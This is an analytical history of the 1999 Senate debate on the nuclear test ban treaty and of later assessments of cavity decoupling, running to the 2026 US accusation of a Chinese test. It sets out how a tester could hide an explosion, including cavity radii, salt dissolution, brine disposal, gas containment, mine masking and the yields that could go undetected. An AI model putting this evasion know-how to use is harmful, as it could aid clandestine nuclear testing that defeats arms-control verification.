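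Senators Lott and Helms went much further. Sykes quotes Lott as telling the Senate that a 70 kt test "can be made to look like a 1-kiloton test", which the treaty's monitoring system would miss. Helms made a similar claim about 60 kt, and said that every country of concern to the United States could decouple its tests, naming North Korea, China and Russia. Lott cited Turnbull for the factor of 70, but seems to have made the inference from that factor to a 70 kt bomb himself.

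The National Research Council later called this claim "doubly false". Under the 1959 rule, decoupling a 70 kt explosion at a depth of 1 km would require a cavity about 105 m in radius, with fourteen times the volume needed for 5 kt. The largest decoupling test on record, at Azgir, was only partly decoupled and had a yield of no more than 10 kt.

The International Monitoring System would have detected a 1 kt signal, and Kyl and Allard both accepted that it would detect an open test of that size. Its designers aimed to detect events of magnitude 4 and above worldwide. Sykes equates magnitude 4 with a tamped explosion of 0.2 to 0.5 kt in hard rock across much of Russia, North Korea and India. In regions that transmit seismic waves poorly, magnitude 4 could correspond to a yield between 0.8 kt and a few kilotons. But monitoring could already detect events well below magnitude 4 in most of the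 countries that worried the senators.

On 6 October, before Lott spoke, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America answered his argument in a joint statement that had taken them a year to prepare. They considered decoupling credible only for countries with long testing experience, and only for "yields of at most a few kilotons". They added that no country could rely on hiding a whole programme of tests.

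Sykes writes that nobody challenged the claims about 60 and 70 kt during the debate. Two of the treaty's supporters did address monitoring. Dorgan dismissed the complaint about it as nonsense that hardly deserved a response. Harry Reid of Nevada conceded that monitors might miss "higher yield 'decoupled' tests" but gave no figure. Listeners could easily have concluded that the two sides agreed on the physics and disagreed only about how much it mattered.

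### The CIA and Novaya Zemlya

The opponents could also cite a *Washington Post* report of 3 October that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance with the treaty. Officials told the paper that Russia had twice in September carried out what might have been nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. The CIA had found the data from seismic and other sensors insufficient for a firm conclusion. Congressional staff had heard the assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

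Kudrik (1999), writing for the environmental group Bellona, said the CIA had released the assessment, but the *Post* story was based on what officials had told a reporter. In the Senate, Kyl soon cited the story as evidence that his view of verification was more than opinion. Lugar, also drawing on the *Post*, added that the suspected tests took place in a large granite cave that had proved effective at muffling them.

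Sykes answered with measurements from Norwegian seismologists, who continuously calculate the smallest event they could detect at Novaya Zemlya. On 23 September, one of the two suspect dates, that limit was magnitude 1.84, and they detected nothing. Any tamped explosion that day must therefore have been smaller than about 1 ton. Sykes thought a fully decoupled one in hard rock was unlikely to have exceeded 15 tons. He also doubted that a cave had been used to muffle a test. The test site has no granite, and natural caves are usually either too shallow to contain a nuclear explosion or full of water, which transmits the shock.

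His limit of 15 tons is less secure than his limit of 1 ton. It implies that a cavity in hard rock hides far less than one in salt, and no one has checked this with a nuclear test. Multiplying by 70 instead gives 70 tons, and allowing for how magnitude rises with yield could push the limit to nearly 300 tons. All of these limits are well below a kiloton. Sykes gives no measurement for the other suspect date, 8 September, and says only that the limits at other times were somewhat higher.

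The CIA and Sykes may both have been right, because they were answering different questions. Russia openly carried out "subcritical" experiments at the site, which release no nuclear energy and which the treaty allows. They take place underground and use much of the same equipment as a real test. Sykes accepts that an outsider would find it hard to tell a yield of zero from a very small one. Seismometers could show that any explosion was tiny without ruling one out.

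The CIA had a poor record at this site. On 16 August 1997, as Clinton was preparing to submit the treaty, a small seismic event occurred in the Kara Sea, near Novaya Zemlya. Two days later the agency issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, and American diplomats protested in Washington and Moscow. Yet the monitoring system's data centre had placed the event well offshore within hours, and seismologists in four countries soon identified it as an earthquake. Sykes infers that American analysts had seen a subcritical experiment on 14 August, located the earthquake with only two stations and entered the coordinates of an old test. In November the CIA accepted that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but would not call it an earthquake.

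Sykes goes on to assert that the same team "undoubtedly" misinformed senators in 1999. He offers no evidence for that beyond the earlier mistake.

### What Sykes proved and what he gave away

Sykes published his rebuttal in the spring of 2000, too late for the debate. Its strongest argument is against Turnbull's claim that many countries could decouple a test in either salt or hard rock.

Hard rock matters because it is found almost everywhere. It usually has joints and faults every few metres or tens of metres, so results from small chemical explosions do not apply to a cavity a thousand times larger. The cracks also let gas out. In 1993 the United States set off 1 kt of chemical explosive containing two tracer gases underground in Nevada, and for months afterwards instruments detected the tracers at the surface along faults. J. E. Carothers, who had headed the panel that checked whether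 American tests would stay contained, said in 1992 that a hard-rock cavity for 20 kt would be unprecedented engineering and that he would not walk into one even in a hard hat.

Salt is better for the tester but much rarer. North Korea has no significant salt deposits, so Helms was wrong to treat it like Russia. The usual way to make a large cavity in salt is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in water. Sykes thinks the need for so much water rules out most of Iran, Libya, Pakistan and western China.

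Depth also limits cavity decoupling. An explosion near the surface may break out, as a Soviet 1.1 kt shot did in 1966 from 165 m down. Below about 1,000 m, an air-filled cavity in salt tends to close up. Soviet engineers made 15 cavities at 1,100 m near the mouth of the Volga to store gas condensate, but lost them all because they did not fill them quickly enough. Commercial cavities exist at 2,000 m, but the brine, oil or compressed gas inside them helps hold up the walls, and a tester would have to remove it.

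After all this, Sykes still concedes that Russia could probably decouple a test in thick salt. What he disputes is the size of explosion it could hide. As a yardstick he took two tiny Soviet explosions in a water-filled cavity at Azgir, which stations abroad had detected at magnitudes 2.8 and 3.0. The yield of a fully decoupled explosion with the same magnitude depends on the decoupling factor:

| Decoupling factor | Yield at magnitude 2.8 | Yield at magnitude 3.0 |
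|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 kt | 3 kt |
| 20 | 0.4 kt | 0.7 kt |

Sykes considers a factor of 20 more realistic than 70, because new stations in and around Russia record the higher frequencies that a cavity muffles less. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) later also concluded that such records make decoupled tests easier to detect. Whether Kyl was right depends on which factor is correct. With a factor of 70, a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion in Russian salt could have escaped seismic detection, much as he said. Sykes would reply that satellites might still spot the digging or the brine, and that gas might leak. These risks give a tester good reason to worry, but they are harder to quantify than a seismic magnitude.

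The rebuttal disproves the claims of Lott and Helms but not a version of Kyl's. Its history is also weak where Sykes calls Teller and Latter's figures a major factor in the 1963 decision to settle for a limited ban, since the dispute over inspections explains most of that decision.

### Which tests had to be caught

In principle, the two sides wanted nearly the same thing from verification. Kyl wanted high confidence that the United States would detect "militarily significant" cheating in time. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, wanted high confidence of detecting any test that could undermine the American deterrent, and pointed out that no arms control treaty had ever been fully verifiable. One official said Clinton's directive called for the ability to identify evasive explosions of "about a few kilotons".

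They disagreed about what a tester could learn from a small explosion. Kyl counted any test that helped a country maintain its weapons or build better ones. He said that American tests of 1 to 10 kt had generally been large enough to prove new designs, and used 1 kt as a conservative cut-off.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, appeared before the Foreign Relations Committee on 7 October. In his Senate testimony that year, as Sykes quotes it, he granted that nobody could be certain a country had not conducted a test below 10 kt, but said that weapons scientists had thoroughly explored the value of such tests and found it minimal. He said that without tests of substantial yield, a country would struggle to build compact fission weapons and could have no real confidence in a hydrogen bomb. He cited a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists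 who advise the government, which found that a useful test of a hydrogen bomb's workings would exceed about 10 kt.

The American test record fits Garwin's view better than Kyl's. Between 1980 and 1984 the most common yields were 7 to 20 kt, and only about 5 per cent of tests were below 1 kt. But Garwin also said that a country new to nuclear weapons might well want a 5 kt fission bomb. Sykes replies that a monitoring limit of a few kilotons would catch a test of such a bomb, which is true but leaves little margin. The real dispute was over decoupled tests of roughly 1 to 3 kt. Russia, which already had thousands of warheads and perhaps the least to learn from testing, was the country best placed to hide them.

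Some opponents wanted the ban to be verifiable at yields too low for any network to detect. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, did not believe that a ban on all yields was verifiable, partly because zero is so low and partly because of decoupling. Kyl warned of "hydronuclear" tests that release less energy than four pounds of explosive. C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection. A cavity is unnecessary at these yields, because a test of a few pounds needs no muffling. If such tests are valuable, the treaty would have a verification problem even without decoupling.

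John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, asked whether the Senate should accept a treaty affecting national security if the case for it was not "beyond a reasonable doubt". He was speaking about the treaty as a whole, and mostly about American warheads. If applied to monitoring, that standard would require proof that no country was hiding nuclear tests.

Bob Kerrey of Nebraska, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, argued that absolute verification was neither attainable nor necessary. He based his case on testimony from General John Gordon, the CIA's deputy director, and on intelligence from satellites, intercepted communications and agents. His argument was sensible but hard to make in public, because he could not describe the evidence. He urged doubtful colleagues to ask for a secret briefing, while anyone could read the *Post* story about the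 CIA.

Helms appealed to precedent, arguing that no earlier president had accepted a permanent ban on tests of all yields, and recalled that Eisenhower had insisted on allowing tests below magnitude 4.75. He did not mention that Eisenhower offered to stop the smaller tests as well, six weeks after proposing that threshold.

### Why the treaty lost

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. It needed 67 votes in favour, so it fell 19 short.

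The main argument against the treaty was about American weapons. Kyl opened with a letter from six former Secretaries of Defense, who wrote that the treaty had "one dominant, inescapable result", a decline in confidence in the American stockpile. The treaty's defenders relied on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, meant to replace explosive tests with computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The laboratories' directors supported it, but when Warner asked how soon it would be ready, two of them said between 2005 and 2010 and Robinson said in 10 to 20 years. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) describes a whole day of argument over the programme in the Armed Services Committee.

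Some of the most prominent opponents did not mention verification, or whether other countries could hide their tests, in their letters. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a long letter about keeping American weapons modern and reliable. Henry Kissinger, Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch wrote a joint letter asking the Senate to postpone the vote.

Decoupling made the stockpile argument more alarming. Opponents feared that the United States would obey the treaty and slowly lose confidence in its warheads while its rivals tested in caverns. Allard made the connection explicit, saying that if the treaty did not affect American capabilities, it would not matter whether anyone could verify it. A senator who trusted the simulations therefore had much less reason to fear a hidden kiloton-scale test, and one who did not trust them had a reason to vote no even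 if every cavity could be monitored.

If decoupling changed an important vote, it was most likely Lugar's. He had managed several arms control treaties through the Senate, and a text in the Congressional Record called his opposition the "kiss-of-death" for this one. Verification was one of his main objections, and he described decoupling as a way to make a test undetectable. But he also complained that the treaty had no serious penalties for cheats, and that an international inspection would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. Correcting him on the physics would not have resolved those objections or his doubts about the stockpile.

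The short schedule mattered because it protected weak claims from scrutiny. The Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings, which its chairman called the final hearing on the treaty. Joseph Biden, its senior Democrat, replied that it was also the first, according to the committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). Other committees had looked at the treaty, as Allard pointed out, and a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee panel had examined its effect on proliferation in 1998. But Sykes counts only one witness in October 1999 who testified specifically about verification, General Gordon, and he testified in secret. Daschle told the Senate that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by comparison, had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

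Congress had by then abolished the OTA, its only office that had published a study of the subject. Sykes and Lugar, who agreed on little else about the treaty, both faulted the White House for doing almost nothing to promote it until days before the vote.

More time would have exposed the 70 kt claim, but I doubt the treaty would have gained 19 votes, because party loyalty was too strong. On 13 October the Senate voted 55 to 45, strictly along party lines, to proceed to the treaty. Many senators, including some opponents, would have preferred not to vote on the treaty at all. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) describes a last attempt by leaders of both parties to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, and names Warner among those who wanted to avoid a formal rejection. Clinton asked in writing for a postponement, but he refused Helms's demand for a promise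 that the treaty would stay off the floor for the rest of his presidency.

After the vote, the consensus among Senate Republicans was that the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing, according to International Information Programs. The country would then forgo testing without gaining the right under the treaty to inspect a suspicious site in Russia or China. The opponents had kept the country's freedom to test again without first withdrawing from a treaty.

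## What a hidden cavity test would require: assessments from 2000 to 2020

The Senate voted in 1999 without settling how large a test another country could hide in a cavity, or what it would gain from one. In mid-2000 General John Shalikashvili, who was advising President Clinton on the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical disputes from the debate. The Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reproduces the summary of the resulting July 2002 report. The panel, which included three former directors of American nuclear weapons laboratories, concluded that nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than 1 or 2 kt.

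William Leith of the US Geological Survey, who had circulated the Liberty Scale, had by then published a longer study of the engineering, *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (2001). It set three conditions for success. The seismic signal has to stay below the level at which networks can detect and identify it, the rock has to contain the radioactive gas, and the digging has to stay hidden from satellites and the public. Leith thought the real uncertainty was over yields between 1 and 10 kt.

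The Obama administration announced in 2009 that it would ask the Senate to reconsider the treaty and, according to Pierce Corden, requested an update of the 2002 report. The National Academies published the update in March 2012. A subcommittee of seismologists contributed an appendix listing nine requirements for a secret test, all of which the tester would have to meet with the same cavity.

### Finding suitable rock

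Salt is the best material for a hidden cavity test. It is strong under a sudden load but flows slowly over long periods, which closes cracks and seals in gas. Leith cites a 1999 paper in which even Sykes, writing with a colleague, judged a salt cavity the most likely way for a country to test significant weapons in secret.

According to the National Academies, Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site, China's Lop Nor and the Indian and Pakistani sites all lack salt thick enough for a decoupling cavity. A country that wanted to test in salt would have to do so away from the tunnels and equipment at its test site. Salt is widespread in Iran and in other parts of China. Russia has less than the Soviet Union had, because most of the large salt basin north of the Caspian Sea is in Kazakhstan. Soviet explosions left eight salt cavities that could fully decouple 1 kt or more, with a maximum of 4.2 kt, but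 all eight are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan. Those in Russia could fully decouple 0.9 kt at most.

Oil companies have mapped the world's salt deposits extensively, so monitors know where to look. Because earthquakes are rare in most salt regions and salt miners do not use large explosions, even a small seismic event there would attract attention. Iran is an exception, because earthquakes occur near some of its salt deposits.

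Leith also considered testing without a cavity in dry, porous rock, which absorbs energy as it crushes. This can lower the magnitude by up to one unit. But he found very few places outside the United States where a tunnel could reach rock that porous, and only one region, the Kalahari desert, where it might exist deep enough to contain a test.

### Digging the cavity and keeping it open

A cavity for a 1 kt test would have a radius of about 25 m and a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. Dissolving that much salt takes about 460,000 cubic metres of fresh water and leaves more than half a million cubic metres of brine to dispose of. Satellites could spot the pumps and tanks, which are conspicuous at the American petroleum reserve in Louisiana, where engineers made storage caverns this way. In some places, though, a tester could draw the water from one aquifer and pump the brine into a deeper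 one, leaving much less to see.

The tester then has to remove the brine, because an explosion in a brine-filled cavity produces a full seismic signal. The storage industry has little experience of doing this, and it discourages or forbids emptying a large cavern without refilling it because the cavern may collapse. No country is known to have fired a nuclear device in a cavity made by dissolving or mining salt, so a tester would have to guess how strong the cavity wall was.

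Hard rock is more stable, but the excavated rock has to be hauled away. The same cavity in granite would produce roughly 175,000 tonnes of broken rock. Leith assumed that a radius of 20 m would be enough for 1 kt in hard rock, but still considered spherical cavities for larger yields expensive and beyond most countries' technology. The National Academies, citing later calculations, put the radius at about 25 m, the same as in salt. This doubles the volume, so the difficulties that Leith expected above 1 kt would begin at 0.5 kt.

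Leith took hard rock seriously mainly because the chamber might not have to be round. A long, narrow chamber is easier to dig because its stability depends on its shortest span. Calculations published in 1991 indicated that a salt chamber four times as long as it was wide would muffle an explosion effectively. Soviet chemical explosions in limestone in 1960 and American ones in a New Mexico mine in 1994 supported this, and Leith accepted chambers up to eight times as long as they were wide. The National Academies objected that such a chamber has more wall area than a sphere of equal volume, so it is more likely to meet a crack, and that the explosion hits its nearest walls harder. Cracks mainly increase the risk of leaks. Leith's evidence on muffling holds for small chemical charges, but nobody has tested it with a nuclear explosion.

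Using an existing mine would save much of the digging and provide an excuse for the rest. But old mines are full of exploratory boreholes, and the tester would have to find and plug every one. The United States once planned to bury nuclear waste in an abandoned salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, and dropped the plan partly because it had no complete record of the boreholes. Satellite radar might also detect any sagging of the ground above a new cavity, during construction or after the explosion.

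### Keeping the gas in

A tamped explosion melts the rock around it, and engineers spent decades learning how to contain such tests. The National Academies consider that experience largely irrelevant to a decoupled test, which does not melt the rock and fills the cavity with gas at up to 100 times atmospheric pressure. Cracks in salt tend to heal after an explosion, but cracks in hard rock stay open.

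Xenon worries testers more than any other gas because it does not react with the rock on its way to the surface. The International Monitoring System samples the air for radioactive xenon. The National Academies estimate that stations might detect it off-site after at least half of all tests near 1 kt or larger, even those by experienced testers. Small tests also leak radioactive material, and workers released 5.9 curies of it when they cleared the air from the tunnel after Millyard, the American cavity shot of 1985.

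With a chance of about half, a tester could still reasonably hope to succeed. In *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, a retrospective from the Livermore laboratory, Péczeli and Goodwin (2020) point out that even emerging nuclear states are getting better at containment. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release more xenon than they used to, which makes it harder to trace a sample to a test.

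Inspectors at the site could do much better. The National Academies expect that they would very probably find evidence of any explosion above about 0.1 kt if they knew its precise location and the host country did not obstruct them. Nobody can order such an inspection until the treaty enters into force.

### Getting the yield right and keeping the secret

A device that yields more than planned is easier to detect because it releases more energy and the cavity muffles that energy less effectively. If a tester sized a cavity to the Latter criterion and the device yielded three times as much as planned, the explosion would overload the cavity about as badly as at Azgir. If the decoupling factor fell from 70 to the 12 to 15 measured there, the signal would be about fifteen times stronger than expected, an increase of 1.2 magnitude units. A cautious tester would dig a larger cavity than the plan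 required, but this would produce more brine or rubble.

This risk is greatest for a country new to nuclear weapons. The 2002 panel noted that it takes considerable experience to design a device with a reliably low yield or to build a cavity that muffles the explosion without leaking.

Miners, drillers, weapons scientists and containment engineers would all know part of the secret. Agents, defectors or intercepted messages could expose it. Péczeli and Goodwin accept that human sources might provide key information, but add that monitors cannot rely on them as they can on a seismometer.

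In 1979 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of about 0.3 kt in a Ukrainian coal mine, and a seismic array in Norway recorded signals from it. The National Academies mention no public identification before 1992, when *The New York Times* reported the explosion. Seismologists then went back to the old records and calculated a magnitude of 3.3. The test was legal at the time and the stations in northern Europe are much better now, but a recorded signal is still of little use until someone recognises it as an explosion.

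### How large a test could stay hidden

Monitoring agencies usually quote the yield that they would detect 90 per cent of the time. A tester who fears exposure will instead want a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice. For tamped explosions in rock that transmits seismic waves well, the National Academies estimate that this requirement lowers the tester's maximum yield from 90 tons to 35 tons across most of the northern continents. The chance that all tests go undetected falls with each additional test, to 73 per cent after three.

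The committee then calculated what a cavity would add. The table gives the yields at which a tester would have a 10 per cent chance of being detected. The committee defined the decoupling factor here as a ratio of yields, which is equivalent to a ratio of amplitudes because its formula treats amplitude as proportional to yield.

| Stations listening | Magnitude | Tamped | Cavity in salt (factor 70) | Cavity in hard rock (factor 20 to 40) |
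|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1,600 km | 2.2 | 6 tons | 0.4 kt | 0.1 to 0.2 kt |
| Further away: Asia, Europe, North Africa, North America | 3.0 | 40 tons | 2.5 kt | 0.7 to 1.4 kt |
| Further away: other regions | 3.4 | 90 tons | 6.2 kt | 1.8 to 3.6 kt |

The distance to the nearest stations matters as much as the cavity. A tester in Asian salt could hide a 2.5 kt explosion if there were only distant stations, but only 0.4 kt if there were good stations nearby. Nearby stations also record higher frequencies, which a cavity muffles less, though this helps less with the smallest tests. Cube-root scaling from the figures for 1 kt suggests that the decoupling factor for a 0.4 kt explosion would not fall to 30 until about 20 hertz, near the top of the range that regional stations often record. The table applies the full factor of 70 even to these stations, so if anything it overstates the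 yield a tester could hide in salt.

The decoupling factor is less certain for hard rock than for salt. It comes from chemical explosions of a few pounds to about 10 tons, and nobody has fired a nuclear device in a hard-rock cavity. Because of this uncertainty, the seismologists recommended that monitors assume a factor of up to 40, but thought a tester should count on no more than 10 to 20 and stay below 0.5 kt.

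Some of the figures could also be too low, because earthquake-prone regions transmit seismic waves less well. A given magnitude there can correspond to a yield two and a half to four times larger. In Iranian salt, the 0.4 kt in the table might become 1 kt or more. Iran would still have to find the water in a dry country and get everything right with no experience of nuclear testing.

The committee concluded from these numbers that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt to keep the chance of detection to 10 per cent. It called larger decoupled tests "decreasingly credible". Its seismologists went further and called tests of 1 to 10 kt with decoupling factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that worried the US government.

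The committee's milder wording has better support. Both groups relied on Azgir as evidence that decoupling works less well above 1 kt, but the cavity there was too small, so the result doesn't show how well a large enough one would work. The practical obstacles are a stronger reason for doubt than the seismic record.

The estimates partly support Senator Kyl's 1999 claim that a decoupled 1 kt test would escape detection. In salt, such a test would register at a magnitude of about 2.4 to 2.6, and the treaty's own International Monitoring System would probably miss it. Good regional stations have a 10 per cent chance of detecting magnitude 2.2 and a 90 per cent chance at 2.8, so they would have a roughly even chance of detecting the test. Kyl was wrong, however, to call the technique "technologically simple".

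### Hiding a test in a mine

The only other method the committee took seriously was mine masking, in which the tester fires the device during a large mine blast and hopes that analysts will take the combined signal for ordinary mining. To break rock more efficiently, miners set off a large blast as a rapid series of small charges, which makes the seismic signal 30 to 100 times weaker than that of a single explosion of the same size. A nuclear device stands out because it releases its energy all at once. Research from 1993 suggested that the hidden explosion could be no more than a tenth the size of the blast. The largest routine mine blasts register at about magnitude 3.9, equivalent to a tamped nuclear test of 200 to 600 tons, so a tester could mask perhaps 20 to 60 tons. The appendix also gives a higher limit of a few hundred tons, but this is hard to believe because a 200-ton test alone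 would produce about as strong a signal as the blast meant to hide it. Hiding a test at a busy mine is also difficult because seismologists can compare any new signal with years of records. A tester could put a decoupling cavity beneath the mine, which would allow a larger yield and provide cover for the digging, but would bring back all the problems of the cavity.

### What a small test would be worth

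Whether a hidden test would be worth the effort depends on what a country could learn from an explosion of less than a kiloton. The reports of 2002 and 2012 reached nearly the same conclusion, that Russia and China were best able to hide a test and could learn the most from it, but that the results would add little to the threat they already pose. They could use small tests to check safety, examine problems in existing warheads or confirm that a compact weapon of up to 1 kt works. The 2012 committee thought Russia might develop new battlefield weapons this way, but that Russia could almost certainly build such weapons from old designs without testing.

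A country new to nuclear weapons would find a test harder to hide and would lack the expertise to learn much from it. It could build a simple, bulky fission bomb without testing, and small secret tests might bring limited improvements. To have confidence in a modern hydrogen bomb, it would need explosions of several kilotons, which monitors would probably detect.

The main weakness in this reasoning is the assumption that a tester needs a series of tests. A government might accept the risk of one test but not of five, and the committee admitted that one might be enough for an established nuclear power confirming a warhead repair or a newcomer checking whether its first bomb worked.

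### The opponents' reply, 2009 to 2012

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008) noted that supporters had published extensively since opponents won the 1999 vote, while opponents had published much less. The Service had to ask opponents for comments to balance its account. The Obama administration's push for ratification led opponents to argue against the treaty again.

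Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (2011) argued in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that the problems of 1999 had persisted or grown worse. He called a ban on tests of any yield unverifiable because the monitoring system would probably miss extremely small ones. He did not mention decoupling or the findings of 2002. He was right about very small tests, and the 2012 committee later agreed that nobody can detect hydronuclear tests, which release almost no nuclear energy, from a distance. But he did not explain what a country would gain from such tests, which was the question the 2002 panel had tried to answer.

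A more serious response came eleven days after the 2012 report. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) published their talks at the Heritage Foundation. John Foster, a former director of Livermore, called the report an excellent contribution. Paul Robinson, the former director of Sandia, had reviewed a draft. He considered it much better than its predecessor, whose panel he said resembled "a stacked deck". He also discussed the 2012 report's findings on evasion one by one.

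Robinson pointed to a finding that evasive tests were credible "below a few kilotons worldwide", and at most a few hundred tons at well-monitored places. He welcomed this as a significant change from the 2002 report. It reads as a looser limit than the 1 or 2 kt of 2002, even though monitoring had improved since then. He also noticed that the finding just before it gave a limit of 1 kt. Most of the difference between the two findings comes from geography, which the committee could have made clearer. The lower limit covers the northern continents and assumes data from regional stations, while the higher one includes parts of the world with much thinner coverage.

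Robinson's best objection was that a cheat would avoid the known test sites and choose somewhere remote. The committee's most impressive figures, such as a detection limit of 5 to 15 tons at Novaya Zemlya, apply only to places that monitors watch closely. The geology supports his objection, because a tester who wants salt has to leave the test site anyway. But the committee's main conclusions do not depend on the figures for test sites. Its table covers whole continents, and its seismologists examined salt deposits far from any test site. Robinson did not say how a tester in a remote place would dispose of the brine, keep the cavity open or contain the gas.

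He also wrongly claimed that the committee, by assuming a cautious tester, had moved the discussion from 1 kt down to 1 ton. The allowance for caution reduces the yield by a factor of about three, not a thousand. The committee discussed tests below 1 ton because of the separate dispute over hydronuclear experiments.

That dispute mattered most to Robinson. He said that other countries could carry out valuable experiments undetected in "apartment-size rooms", while the United States could not do them at all. Hiding a test in such a room is physically plausible. By the usual rule for salt, a deep room of 250 cubic metres would fully decouple an explosion of about 4 tons. But even a tamped explosion of that size would probably go unnoticed in most places, so the tester would have little need to decouple it.

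The opponents could make this argument because the United States had decided, before the treaty existed, to seek a ban on tests of any yield. Péczeli and Goodwin recount that in April 1993 the government agencies concerned, including the Defense Department and the intelligence community, agreed to recommend a limit of 1 kt, which they were confident they could verify. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary argued for zero instead, and Clinton adopted her position in August 1995. Cavities could have hidden larger tests under a 1 kt limit too, but the zero-yield ban also covered tests too small for anyone to monitor from outside, even without a cavity.

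Robinson engaged with the findings, but his case rested on the value of tests far smaller than those at issue in the decoupling debate. He feared that Russia would know its warheads worked while the United States could only inspect its own. The 2002 panel had answered that secret Russian tests to check its warheads would not add to the threat as long as the United States could maintain its weapons by other means. The 2012 committee reported that the directors of the American laboratories would rather spend money on simulations and other experiments than on hydronuclear tests, even if such tests were allowed. This weakens Robinson's claim that the United States faced a serious disadvantage, though the committee agreed that such tests could benefit Russia somewhat.

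### The view from Livermore in 2020

The Senate did not take up the treaty again. Péczeli and Goodwin reviewed the debate in 2020 and replied directly to Kyl that decoupling was not as simple, or as sure to succeed, as he had suggested. Their reply carries some weight because Goodwin had designed nuclear weapons and run Livermore's weapons programme.

However, their account of the cavity contains mistakes. They give a radius of about 50 m for fully decoupling 1 kt, which is twice the National Academies' figure and means eight times the volume. They expect a 25 m cavity to reduce the apparent yield only about tenfold. Both figures make the digging look much harder than it is. They also write that the Salmon and Sterling tests took place in a cavity made by dissolving salt, but the Salmon explosion created the cavity used for Sterling. This mistake matters because it suggests that someone has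 already tested in a cavity made by dissolving salt, the method a secret tester would be most likely to use.

Their conclusion does not depend on these errors. By 2020 the International Monitoring System was about 90 per cent complete, although the stations in Iran were switched off and those in China had come online only in the previous few years. Péczeli and Goodwin thought that the system could probably detect militarily significant tests at known sites, down to a few tons if the explosion was tamped. They were less sure about covert sites, and thought that Russia and China could carry out some tests without detection. American satellites and other intelligence sources might make up for the gaps in the network, but Péczeli and Goodwin could not judge how well without classified information.

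## From scenario to accusation, 2019 to 2026

Senator Kyl suggested in 1999 that China might already be hiding nuclear tests in cavities, but the US government took much longer to make that claim officially. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". That wording could cover subcritical experiments, which the CTBT allows, and *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) notes that the department stopped short of finding a violation. The same year, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke of preparations for a low-yield test at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a paper from the Polish research institute PISM, the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking outside access to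 its seismic sensors.

The United States made the accusation directly on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling "to hide their activities from the world". The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) contains the full speech, which devotes one paragraph to the matter. DiNanno gave no site or yield for the 2020 test and cited no seismic data. He made the accusation to explain why President Trump had ordered the Pentagon the previous autumn to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

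DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He was describing planned tests, but the figure was soon applied to the alleged 2020 test. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), a report in the state-owned *China Daily*, used it for tests that China had allegedly already carried out, including the one in 2020.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In July, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in China Daily, celebrated thirty years of a moratorium that it presented as unbroken. The timing of DiNanno's speech gave China some reason to suspect a pretext, but American motives in 2026, like Teller's in 1959, do not settle whether the accusation is true.

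### One station in Kazakhstan

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than "a singular explosion", according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he declined to say how big the test had been and did not elaborate on what China gained from it.

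The station, at Makanchi, belongs to the International Monitoring System, which the CTBTO runs. The CTBTO (2026) had already responded to DiNanno on the day of his speech, reporting no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020 and saying that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) added in a second statement that the system had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below about 500 tonnes, the level at which the system can identify a nuclear explosion, so the CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence.

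Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, says it is unclear why the organisation mentioned the two events only in its second statement. One likely reason is that they were too small for its routine catalogue. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports that the organisation's analyst-reviewed catalogue contains only one event for the region that day, a far stronger one of magnitude 3.87 that came an hour and twenty minutes after the two. The first statement was also responding to reports of tests "in the hundreds of tonnes", and there was little to mention on that scale.

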